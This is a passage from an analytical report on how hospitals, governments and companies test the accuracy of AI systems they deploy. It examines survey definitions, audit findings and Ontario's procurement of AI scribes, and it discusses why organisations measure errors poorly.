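| 82% | 2024 | 1,587 with predictive AI in the health record | Tested at least a few models | ONC |
| 71% | 2024 | The same 1,587 | Tested all or most models | ONC |
| 66% | 2024 | 1,752 with predictive AI in the record or elsewhere | Tested all or most models | Everson and colleagues |
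| 80% | 2023 | 1,696 with predictive AI in the health record | Tested at least a few models | ONC |
| 63% | 2023 | The same 1,696 | Tested all or most models | ONC |
| 61% | 2023 | The same 1,696 | Probably tested all or most models | Nong and colleagues |

The biggest difference comes from hospitals that answered "some" or "few". A hospital that has tested one of its twelve models counts towards the 82% but not the 71%. Nong's study seems to use the stricter rule, because its 44% for bias equals ONC's 2023 figure for all or most models, and the looser rule would have given 73%. MedTech Dive also reports that the study included 1,696 hospitals with models, the same number as in ONC's analysis. The remaining two-point gap may come from weighting or from how the researchers treated blank answers.

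The share also depends on which hospitals are counted. Everson and colleagues also included 165 hospitals that use predictive models only outside the health record. If none of the 165 had tested most of their models, the share would have dropped from 71% to about 64%, ignoring survey weights. The published share was 65.6%, so either very few of these hospitals had tested most of their models or the researchers counted some blank answers as a lack of testing.

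People tend to leave out these definitions when they repeat the numbers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, many hospitals in Nong's study "are not evaluating their tools internally for accuracy". But in the 2023 survey 17% of hospitals had tested some or few of their models, so nearly half of the hospitals that had not tested "all or most" of their models had tested at least a few. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, states that 70.7% of adopting hospitals assessed accuracy. This matches the stricter 2024 figure, and a reader could easily conclude that the other 29% did no assessments. The review also cites survey data in which 47.4% of hospitals did none, so the two percentages cannot describe the same hospitals under the same definition.

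Everson and colleagues make a similar slip in describing their own results. They checked whether each hospital tested most or all of its models for accuracy, tested most or all for bias, and monitored most or all after launch. Of the hospitals with models, 46.7% met all three criteria and 32.6% met none. Their discussion describes the second group as hospitals where "none of these practices were followed", but many of them had probably tested a few models or had a respondent who didn't know.

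### What a positive answer covers

ONC describes the rise from 63% to 71% as a trend towards more thorough evaluation. The rise shows that more hospitals reported testing most of their models, but the questionnaire has no questions about the date of the last test, the number of cases, the ground truth or the result. Michigan Medicine, where Epic's first sepsis model did poorly, could give the same answer as a hospital where the model did well, or one where two doctors had looked through 30 charts.

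The data can also come from another hospital in the same health system. A rural hospital may answer "all" because its parent organisation tested the models at a large teaching hospital in another city. This may be sensible for a 20-bed hospital, which would need years to collect enough sepsis cases of its own. But the test then measures accuracy on another hospital's patients and equipment.

A hospital can answer "most" and still leave many of its models untested. In the 2025 survey, hospitals with at least one use of AI reported more than nine uses on average (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). If each use had its own model, a hospital with nine could truthfully answer "most" after testing only five. The survey has no question about which models were tested. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals using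 predictive AI for billing rose from 36% to 61%, while the share using it to predict inpatients' health stayed at about 92%. The survey counts a test of a billing model the same as a test of a sepsis model, although a missed case of sepsis does far more harm than a wrong billing prediction.

One person answers the survey for the whole hospital, and that person may not have done the testing. In 2024, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated AI committee as accountable for evaluation, 60% named heads of departments, and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one body. A chief information officer may therefore not know about a test the radiologists ran, or may assume they ran one when they did not. In 55% of hospitals, those accountable included a senior executive such as the chief information officer, so respondents were often reporting on their own work.

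Some of the hospitals that answered "don't know" may have tested their models. If all of them had tested most of their models, the 2024 figure would be 86% instead of 71%. But a hospital where the best-informed person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models is unlikely to be using the results in its decisions.

Hospitals that don't respond at all are a larger source of doubt. The response rate was 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. *From exchange to action*, a study of other questions in the same survey, found that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to answer in 2024, possibly because they had fewer resources. Analysts give more weight to the hospitals of these kinds that do respond, which corrects for size, location and ownership. But a small hospital with time for a questionnaire may also have more time for testing, and the weighting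 doesn't correct for that. If 71% of responding hospitals had tested most of their models but only 40% of the others had, the national figure would be about 56% at a response rate of 51%.

Most of these weaknesses make the reported figures too high, so the 71% probably overestimates the share of hospitals that have locally validated most of their models in the way described in the previous section.

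### Large systems and small hospitals

Hospitals with more resources report more testing. Nong's team found that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a multi-hospital system, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. ONC's breakdown shows the size of the differences. Its figures for testing and monitoring fit the stricter definition, which counts only hospitals that do so for all or most of their models.

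| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI, 2024 | Tested accuracy, 2023 | Tested accuracy, 2024 | Evaluated or monitored after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| All others | 80% | 63% | 74% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 57% | 60% | 51% |
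| Urban | 81% | 65% | 75% | 62% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 90% | 69% | 80% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 50% | 53% | 52% | 49% |

The national increase in testing came from the better-off hospitals. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that test rose by ten percentage points among members of hospital systems and eleven among customers of the leading vendor, Epic. It did not rise among independent hospitals, critical access hospitals or customers of other vendors. These figures compare each year's respondents rather than tracking the same hospitals, so small changes mean little. But they show no sign that the hospitals that test least are catching up.

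The columns on use and testing can be combined. Out of 100 independent hospitals, 37 use predictive AI and about 15 have tested most of it, so 22 haven't or don't know. Out of 100 system hospitals, 86 use it and about 65 have tested most of it, which leaves 21. The same calculation gives about 20 for both critical access hospitals and other hospitals. Small hospitals are less likely to test their models but also less likely to have any, so poorly tested predictive AI is about as common among them as among other hospitals. An effort to improve testing that reached only small and remote hospitals would miss most of the hospitals that use such AI.

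Nong points out that hospitals with fewer resources tend to buy models "off the shelf", designed for patients who may differ greatly from their own. These hospitals therefore need a local test more than a teaching hospital that built a model from its own records. Eight in ten hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from their health record vendor. Everson and colleagues conclude that, because many hospitals evaluate only part of what they use, it is more important that these vendors ensure their models are effective and safe.

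### Generative AI has spread faster than the figures on testing

All of the percentages above concern predictive AI, which is no longer the most common kind in US hospitals. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 69% for predictive AI. Use of generative AI tools built into the health record almost doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper says that generative AI use more than doubled, but it compares the 77% with the 32%, which covered only built-in tools. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. AI wrote discharge summaries at 34% of hospitals, and 32% had a chatbot for patients.

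The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question about testing these tools on the hospital's own data, and gives "usefulness of generated text" as its example of accuracy for generative AI. Usefulness is different from accuracy. A doctor may find a drafted note very useful because it saves ten minutes, even though it leaves out an allergy. A hospital could reasonably answer that it had evaluated accuracy if it had only asked its doctors whether they liked the software, and nobody had compared any notes with the recordings.

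Richwine and colleagues analysed who uses generative AI, where the tools come from and what they do, but reported no results on evaluation. Their study shows that note-writing software has spread to nearly three-quarters of hospitals, but not how many of them check the notes.

The 2024 survey suggests indirectly that the early users of generative AI were not, as a group, the most thorough testers. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI with those that planned to start within a year. After adjusting for other differences, hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be early users than hospitals that did only one. The researchers suggest that some careful hospitals had the technical capacity but waited for better evidence. Hospitals that did no evaluation were also less likely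 to be early users, so early use did not simply rise as testing fell.

The questions also lag behind the technology. For 2026 the American Hospital Association (2026) added AI agents, which carry out tasks such as scheduling on their own, to its questions about use, but its questions about evaluation still cover only predictive models and generative AI. Hospitals therefore have no separate place to report whether anyone tested their agents. The association also dropped a 2025 question on whether users of AI tools can see information about how the developer built and tested them.

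### Dutch government bodies

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an investigation of AI in 70 organisations of the Dutch central government. The organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, so at most 125 were in regular use. For 35% of the systems in use, or up to about 44 systems, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations.

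Some organisations had never set goals for a system, so they had nothing to compare its performance with. In other cases, they did not know whether the system was successful. An organisation with clear goals can find out by labelling a sample of old cases, but one without goals first has to decide what the system is for.

Organisations may not have measured the accuracy of the other 65% of systems. A speech-to-text program could be "living up to expectations" because it saves staff time, whatever its error rate. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes of this kind and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. The organisations also made these judgments themselves. They classified most of their systems as "minimal risk", which the Netherlands Court of Audit found they had an incentive to do.

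The organisations rated 82 of the 141 systems they had abandoned, or 58%, as having performed as expected or better. Some had ended because nobody had the capacity to develop them further. An organisation may therefore drop a system that works or keep one without knowing whether it works, so a public body's continued use of an AI system is poor evidence that the system is accurate.

Outsiders could do little to find out how well the systems performed, because only 5% of them appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. The figures also come from an early stage, when 88% of the organisations used no more than three systems. Accuracy should be easier to track in an organisation with three systems than in a hospital with nine or more uses, yet many of these organisations could not say how well their systems performed.

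### Ten systems at the Pentagon

In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Department of Defense. According to the report, defence officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The cases GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Four said none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI.

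GAO warned against applying these results to the whole department. Even if the ten uses had been a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. In the seven positive cases, an office said only that it expected monitoring to take place, which is weaker than a hospital's statement that it has already tested a model. Monitoring can also consist of checking that the system is running, without comparing its outputs with the right answers.

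The three "don't know" answers are still informative because GAO asked about a specific system, not a whole portfolio. A hospital's IT chief may lose track of a dozen models, but an office answering questions about one AI use should know whether anyone will check its outputs. The department's Responsible AI Division was meant to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, but it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

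### Records at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's watchdog, reported on how the IRS checks the data behind its high-impact AI. The inspectors went further than the surveys by looking for records of the tests.

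FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that managers and data scientists told the watchdog the IRS had been completing data quality checks for its AI systems. Of five systems, however, four had no testing documentation, and only one had documents setting out the procedures used in testing. The officials responsible agreed that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks.

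The staff may have examined the data properly without recording it. But without a record, nobody can repeat the check after the data change, compare two years, or tell how careful it was. The inspectors also focused on the quality and suitability of the models' input data. Good data make accurate outputs more likely, but an agency could document every data check and still not know how often its system picks the wrong tax return.

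The hospital figures rest on the same kind of statement that the IRS staff made. The IRS rate of one in five can't be applied to hospitals, because it comes from only five systems at one agency and hospitals work under different rules. But the IRS case shows that the result can depend heavily on whether an investigator accepts the answer or asks for the documentation. A hospital survey could partly check the answers by asking for the date and sample size of the latest test, which would be hard to give without looking at a record.

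An organisation can also collect performance data that don't measure accuracy. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the same inspector general found the IRS's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable, which limits the agency's ability to tell whether the chatbots work. If surveyed, the IRS could still have truthfully answered that it monitors them. This matters because incorrect answers from the chatbots could lead people to file incorrect tax returns (Cohn, 2026, *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*).

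Suppose an agency counts a chat as a success if the user never asks for a human. A taxpayer who gets a wrong but convincing answer will leave satisfied, while one who gets a correct but unwelcome answer may ask to speak to someone. The success rate could go up while accuracy goes down. The performance score in New York's ShotSpotter contract had a similar flaw, because it counted every alert as a real shooting.

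The best evidence on accuracy in use therefore comes from a few cases in which people outside the organisation collected results, as researchers did for Epic's sepsis model and auditors did for New York's gunshot alerts. These cases provide actual numbers, but people choose to study systems that are widespread or controversial, so the results can't show how accurate a typical hospital's or agency's AI is.

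### Private companies

The hospital survey exists because the health department pays for it, and public auditors mainly examine public bodies. Neither source covers banks that score loan applicants, insurers that sort claims or shops whose chatbots answer customers, so neither can be used to estimate how many such companies test their AI.

For-profit hospitals are the only private businesses shown as a separate group in these figures, and they report the most testing. In 2024, 83% of those with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 72% of non-profit hospitals and 53% of government-owned ones. The for-profit shares were also 83% for bias testing and 81% for evaluation or monitoring after launch. These three shares are unusually close, whereas those for non-profit hospitals were 72%, 55% and 56%.

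One possible explanation is that a few large chains give the same answers for all their hospitals. The share of for-profit hospitals with predictive AI that reported using models of their own fell from 83% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. Hundreds of independent businesses are unlikely to have abandoned their own models in one year, but a change in how one or two chains answered could produce that drop. If so, the 83% reflects the policies of a few head offices more than the separate practices of 222 hospitals.

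For-profit hospitals may also be less willing to answer. In a separate 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association, 57.7% of not-for-profit and government hospitals answered at least one question about AI use, compared with 31.3% of hospitals owned by private equity firms and 25.2% of other for-profit hospitals, according to *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*. About three-quarters of the hospitals in that last group did not answer, so the group's average could change a great deal if they did.

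Enforcement cases, such as the FTC's against Workado, give more detail about single companies. But regulators pick companies they suspect of a problem, so these cases can't show how common the problem is. The Workado case also concerned the seller's claims, and the FTC's complaint did not depend on whether customers had tested the detector on their own text before relying on it.

Companies that sell software for testing or monitoring AI have a commercial reason to survey their market, because a finding that most businesses fail to test their AI helps sell the product. A sample drawn from their existing customers, however, would make testing look more common than it is. Such a survey deserves little weight unless it states who received the questions, how many replied and what counted as a test. The definition of a test matters most for companies that buy general-purpose models. A manager who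 has read the developer's benchmark scores, tried a dozen prompts and watched a demonstration may sincerely report having evaluated the system without knowing how often it is wrong on the company's own cases.

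## Why organisations measure it poorly

The Canadian province of Ontario tested AI note-takers before offering them to doctors. Every vendor it approved had made errors in the test, but the province scored the bids in a way that gave those errors little effect on the outcome. Most of the reasons organisations measure accuracy poorly appear in this case, and few are technical.

### Ontario's AI scribes

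An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, invited vendors of these tools to bid for a place on an approved list. It consulted the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health and OntarioMD when designing the process. Since April 2025, doctors and other health workers have been able to buy from the list, though they can also buy elsewhere. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how 20 vendors won approval.

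In the first stage, vendors declared that they met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored each bid out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
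| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion. The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy. But a vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks for everything else.

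To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent all vendors the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their software out of the evaluators' sight and sent back the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. A vendor could therefore have processed a recording several times and submitted the best note. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then compared the notes with the conversations.

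In testing, nine of the 20 systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes lacked such details.

Two recordings are too few to estimate any vendor's error rate. A scribe that gets the drug wrong in one consultation out of ten has an 81% chance of getting it right in both tests. Because all the vendors used the same recordings, one unclear drug name could explain all 12 wrong drugs. The results do not mean that scribes get the drug wrong 60% of the time. They were a good reason to run a larger test, but under the scoring rules a vendor could lose at most 20 points because of them.

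### What the government and doctors replied

Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future, because it thinks the combined weight of the first-stage requirements and the scored criteria is appropriate. This is a weak defence for accuracy, because the first stage only required vendors to declare that their notes were comprehensive. The agency agreed to set minimum scores, which could matter more than a higher weight. A minimum of 15 out of 20 for accuracy would have excluded a vendor with the average accuracy score, however well it did on everything else.

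Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that scribes save them around five hours of clerical work a week, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). He also said that the errors had arisen only in testing, which is true of those in the audit. But the auditors did not examine notes from real consultations, so their findings don't show that the tools are more accurate there. The tools were already in use by then. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, Auditor General Shelley Spence recalls asking her own doctor, who was using one, to check the transcript.

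Several doctors objected that the tests were out of date. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, said that models had become much more accurate since 2024 and that doctors are responsible for verifying every note. The consultant Will Falk made similar points in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), adding that the audit did not cover current use. Li and Falk are probably right that the tools have improved, but the auditors were criticising the procedure, which could let through an inaccurate product in any year.

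Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff are family doctors who use AI scribes. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified reports was more significant than the hallucinations the press focused on.

### Purchasing that rewards other things

Outside Ontario, the evidence on why organisations measure poorly comes mostly from practitioners' accounts. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They recorded the obstacles people named, so their work doesn't show how common each obstacle is. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers in detail 13 purchases by four federal agencies. GAO chose them for variety, so they don't represent federal purchasing as a whole.

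Purchasing teams can most easily score what a bidder can document. Checking whether a company has an office in Ontario takes minutes, while checking the accuracy of the clinical notes its software writes requires recordings, clinicians and an agreed definition of an error. Accuracy can go unmeasured when the buyer never asked for AI. The General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that no requirement called for, so nobody had written down what it had to get right.

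The need to buy quickly can also limit testing. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that awarding a standard contract can take two years. The disaster agency FEMA needed, sooner than that, a tool for drafting local disaster plans, so it ordered one under an existing contract. That contract limited the terms FEMA could add, and the agency could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase.

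Once a tool is in use, its benefits are easier to see than its errors. Canada Health Infoway ran a national programme that funded AI scribes for up to 10,000 clinicians. Unlike Ontario, it included live demonstrations in its vendor testing. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that about 90% of clinicians rated the tool as valuable and about 80% reported a much lighter mental load, but it lists no error rate. The programme covers about 1.2 million consultations a month. If one note in a thousand contained a serious uncorrected error, that would be 1,200 notes a month, and most clinicians could still be very satisfied.

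### Taking the vendor's word

Self-attestation costs the buyer almost nothing and lets the purchase go ahead on time, but it doesn't help the buyer tell a careful vendor from one that exaggerates. In Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside security report or certificate, and five submitted no assessment of security threats and privacy risks. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents. Supply Ontario also accepted, without evidence, their word that patient data stayed in Canada.

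An unverified claim can look like a verified one by the time it reaches the user. Supply Ontario's page for buyers, *Tender-20123*, states that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". Bidders could instead give a date by which they would have the documents, but a doctor reading the page would reasonably conclude that every vendor on the list had provided a certification. Giancola and Vescera report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked* that one approved product had a website with testimonials from doctors who seem not to exist.

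Buyers can also fail to act on weaknesses that a vendor admits. Ontario bought a system that compares faces to check people's identity for online government services. The vendor's 2022 report called its test group of 214 people "too small". A later test of whether the system could detect fakes included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had not challenged the report on either test and had no plan for more representative tests.

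With 214 people, even a perfect result would prove little about smaller groups. If 21 of them, about a tenth, belonged to one ethnic group and the system accepted them all, it could still be wrongly rejecting up to 13% of that group in the wider population. The ministry says it has since planned a phased launch with more diverse testers and in-person alternatives, but the auditors have not yet verified this.

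### Many units and no owner

Supply Ontario ran the scribe purchase, the Ministry of Health helped pay for the programme, OntarioMD and Ontario Health supplied the evaluators, and doctors use the notes. Each had some reason to think another was responsible for accuracy. According to Raza and Spithoff, doctors had heard that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". The government answers concerns about accuracy by pointing to the doctors.

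Responsibility can easily become unclear, especially after a system launches. Ontario's formal process for approving AI projects in its ministries has a final step for tracking them after approval, but the province has not decided who does the tracking, how or by when. In the US, too, most hospitals with predictive AI name more than one body as accountable for evaluating it.

Knowledge about errors also gets lost between units. FEMA officials noticed that a system used to assess disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, and GAO warned that staff elsewhere who used the same contract might not learn how reliable the system had been. FEMA has since retired the system.

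GAO found that none of the four agencies required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI. One VA system searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The VA compared the system with its existing tools, decided that the improvement did not justify the extra cost, and dropped it in January 2023. Nobody documented the lessons, although the VA has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

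### No goal or baseline set in advance

Without a performance target, no result counts as a failure, so a manager has little reason to pay for a test. Maven, a US system that finds potential military targets in images, began without well-defined requirements because the Department of Defense wanted the technology quickly. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award the next contracts. The Dutch organisations that could not say whether their AI systems met expectations had sometimes not set a performance target either.

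Organisations without a goal tend to count whatever their software already records. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues called this the "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Ontario's ministry tracked how many civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, but had set no target for usage. Usage figures also don't show how often the chatbot's answers are right.

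The scribe test also lacked a baseline, since the auditors report no comparison with notes that doctors wrote from the same two recordings. Clinicians' own notes contain errors and omissions too, as Asgari and colleagues pointed out, so neither supporters nor critics of the scribes can tell from this test whether a scribe that misses something in one note out of five is better or worse than a doctor.

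### Cost and scarce skills

Workshop participants said that monitoring was expensive, especially when people have to judge the outputs, and that qualified staff were hard to hire. Vendors won't build monitoring features that customers refuse to pay for. Internal rules also slow the work. One participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

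Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. Staff on a VA project to automate parts of benefits claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. A shortage of skills can therefore weaken measurement before testing starts, because staff may not know what to ask for. Workshop participants said that an organisation without enough experts may also not notice its own blind spots.

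Lack of time explains poor measurement better in small organisations than in large ones. Suppose a clinician needs 20 minutes to check a scribe's note against the recording. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point requires 1,825 notes, which would take some 600 hours to check. No family practice can spare that much time. Testing the products of all 20 vendors would take about 12,000 hours. If 5,000 doctors each save the five hours a week that the minister cites, they save 25,000 hours a week, so the province could have tested every product thoroughly using about half the time saved in one week.

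An organisation pays for a test immediately, while the harm from an error often comes later and falls on someone else, such as a patient or taxpayer. Participants in the workshops mentioned a lack of incentives to worry about harm to such people. Skipping a test can therefore be in the organisation's interest even when the total benefit to everyone affected would justify the cost.

### Vendors control the data and the versions

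A deployer that wants to test a bought system depends on what the vendor lets it see. Workshop participants spoke of "information asymmetry" because they often did not know what outside applications did with their data. Vendors treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. Contracts can even restrict whether a deployer may share the system's outputs. FEMA did not secure the right to share its damage assessments when it signed the contract, so it could not give them to state and federal partners, who could have compared them with what they saw on the ground.

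Vendors also decide when a system changes. Participants found it hard to keep up with rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features. A test looks like wasted money to a manager who expects the vendor to replace the version before the test is finished. The General Services Administration has taken the opposite view for a chatbot platform it offers to other agencies. It runs the same tests on leading models over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their higher prices.

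Privacy rules can also remove the evidence needed to measure accuracy. Supply Ontario wants scribe software to destroy its notes once a doctor has reviewed them and uploaded the final version to the patient's record. This protects patients if someone breaks into the vendor's computers. But unless the clinic keeps a copy of the draft, nobody can later compare it with the final note to see what the doctor corrected.

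### Rewards for a low-risk label

Many rules sensibly demand more testing of riskier AI systems, but they often let the organisation assess the risk itself. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, points out in the Court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* that a government body has an incentive to label a system "minimal risk" because it then avoids some of the requirements. A wrong label can also go uncorrected, because an organisation that hasn't measured a system's errors may sincerely think the risk is low and is then not required to measure them.

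The Dutch auditors identified this incentive but did not show how many labels were wrong. Many of the labels may be correct, since most of the systems mainly served internal processes.

US federal agencies face a similar temptation. They have to do extra testing and monitoring for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights or safety. An agency can argue that its staff make the decisions and that the AI output is only one of several inputs. If it succeeds, the system doesn't count as high-impact, even if staff accept nearly every output.

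Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on the country. A participant in the discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute noted that scribes generally fall outside Canada's rules for medical devices. In England, the National Health Service told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, and vendors must meet clinical requirements on accuracy. The same scribe can therefore need evidence of accuracy in England but only a vendor's declaration in Canada.

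### Does human review make measurement unnecessary?

Crawford, Li and Falk all defend the scribes by saying that a doctor checks the notes. If the check works, errors in the drafts waste some of the doctor's time but never reach the patient, so measuring them is not urgent. This defence depends on reviewers looking at each output, noticing its errors and correcting them.

Ontario cannot show that doctors review each note. OntarioMD's guidelines tell them to, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The auditors recommended such a confirmation, and Supply Ontario has agreed to study whether it is feasible. It would prove only that a doctor had clicked a button. Doctors also have a reason to hurry, because a careful check could use up much of the time the software saves. For a doctor who sees 100 patients a week, saving five hours a week works out to three minutes per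 patient.

Doctors are better placed than most reviewers to notice errors, because they took part in the conversation and chose the drug. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his scribe had recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq, and a patient who had two drinks a week as a non-drinker. He corrected both errors. Other doctors spell out drug names or repeat key details aloud, which should prevent some errors. But examples like Haque's can't show how often review fails, because doctors can only describe the errors they noticed.

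Some errors are also much harder to notice than a wrong country. Nothing on the page shows that a detail is missing, and missing mental-health details were the most common fault in Ontario's test. An invented "no masses found" looks like an ordinary physical examination result. Even the two clinicians who checked every sentence in the study by Asgari and colleagues sometimes disagreed. A doctor who finishes the day's notes in the evening may be working from memory. Doctors may also trust a draft too much, as they sometimes did with the models in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

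According to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, an article by the law firm Gluckstein, officials say they have received no reports of patient harm involving the roughly 5,000 Ontario doctors who use AI scribes. This is only mildly reassuring, because if a note leaves out a patient's depression, the harm may appear months later at another clinic, where nobody would connect it with the scribe.

Errors made by AI scribes are the easiest to correct. Supply Ontario requires that doctors be able to edit the notes, and a doctor who sees the wrong drug in a note can fix it in seconds. Reviewers in other jobs may have less power to correct errors. A benefits clerk who doubts a fraud score might need a supervisor's permission to ignore it, and a clerk who is penalised for slow work may not ask.

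Suppose 10% of drafts contain a serious error. Doctors read 80% of the drafts carefully, notice 70% of the errors in those, and correct 95% of what they notice. They remove 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 53% of the errors, so 4.7% of the final notes still contain one. If they read only half of the drafts carefully, the figure is 6.7%. Human review can therefore make a system much safer, but its effect depends on rates that Ontario has not published. An organisation that relies on review has to measure both the system's accuracy and how well the review works, or measure the accuracy of the final product directly. The Swedish mammography trial measured the final product, so its researchers can say that radiologists and AI work well together.

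### When measuring less makes sense

For some uses, testing an AI system takes more time than its errors waste. Suppose an office uses AI to transcribe 2,000 internal meetings a year, and one transcript in 20 contains an error that wastes five minutes of somebody's time. Staff would lose about eight hours a year to errors. Measuring the error rate to within two percentage points would mean checking 457 transcripts. At ten minutes each, that would take 76 hours, about as much time as the errors would waste in nine years. The result would also be useless if the office would keep the software at any plausible error rate.

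Many government systems are probably of this kind. Irrgang says many of the Dutch systems for internal operations carry few risks and already make the government more efficient. Heavy testing requirements for such systems would take up the time of experts whom agencies need elsewhere.

Testing can also delay useful systems. If AI scribes save each doctor five hours a week, holding them up for three months would lose 5,000 doctors 325,000 hours. Participants at the C.D. Howe Institute generally saw under-investment in healthcare AI as a greater risk than wider use, provided that safeguards on accuracy, bias and security keep pace. The risk of delay is a serious argument against waiting for perfect evidence, but a weaker one against measuring at all, since an organisation can keep testing a system while people use it.

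Measuring less is easiest to justify when an error does little harm, will be noticed soon, and is easy to undo. An error in a clinical note often meets none of these conditions. The next doctor may rely on a wrong drug in the record, and the longer it stays there, the harder it is to trace. Because note-taking looks like clerical work, organisations can easily put AI scribes in the same category as tools that transcribe office meetings.

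Even when the stakes seem low, somebody has to confirm whether the errors do little harm. Checking 30 random transcripts would take the office about five hours. If none contained an error, fewer than 10% of all the transcripts would probably contain one. If several contained serious errors, such as a decision attributed to the wrong person, the office would know that it had misjudged the stakes.

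## Evaluation by the organisation itself

A team that tests its own AI system is doing internal evaluation, but a manager cannot rely much on the result. The team chooses the cases, defines what counts as an error and decides when to stop testing, and it usually wants the project to go ahead. An organisation can make the result more trustworthy by having staff who did not build or buy the system test it, and by letting them stop its use. It also needs to write down the pass mark before the test and keep a record that others can inspect.

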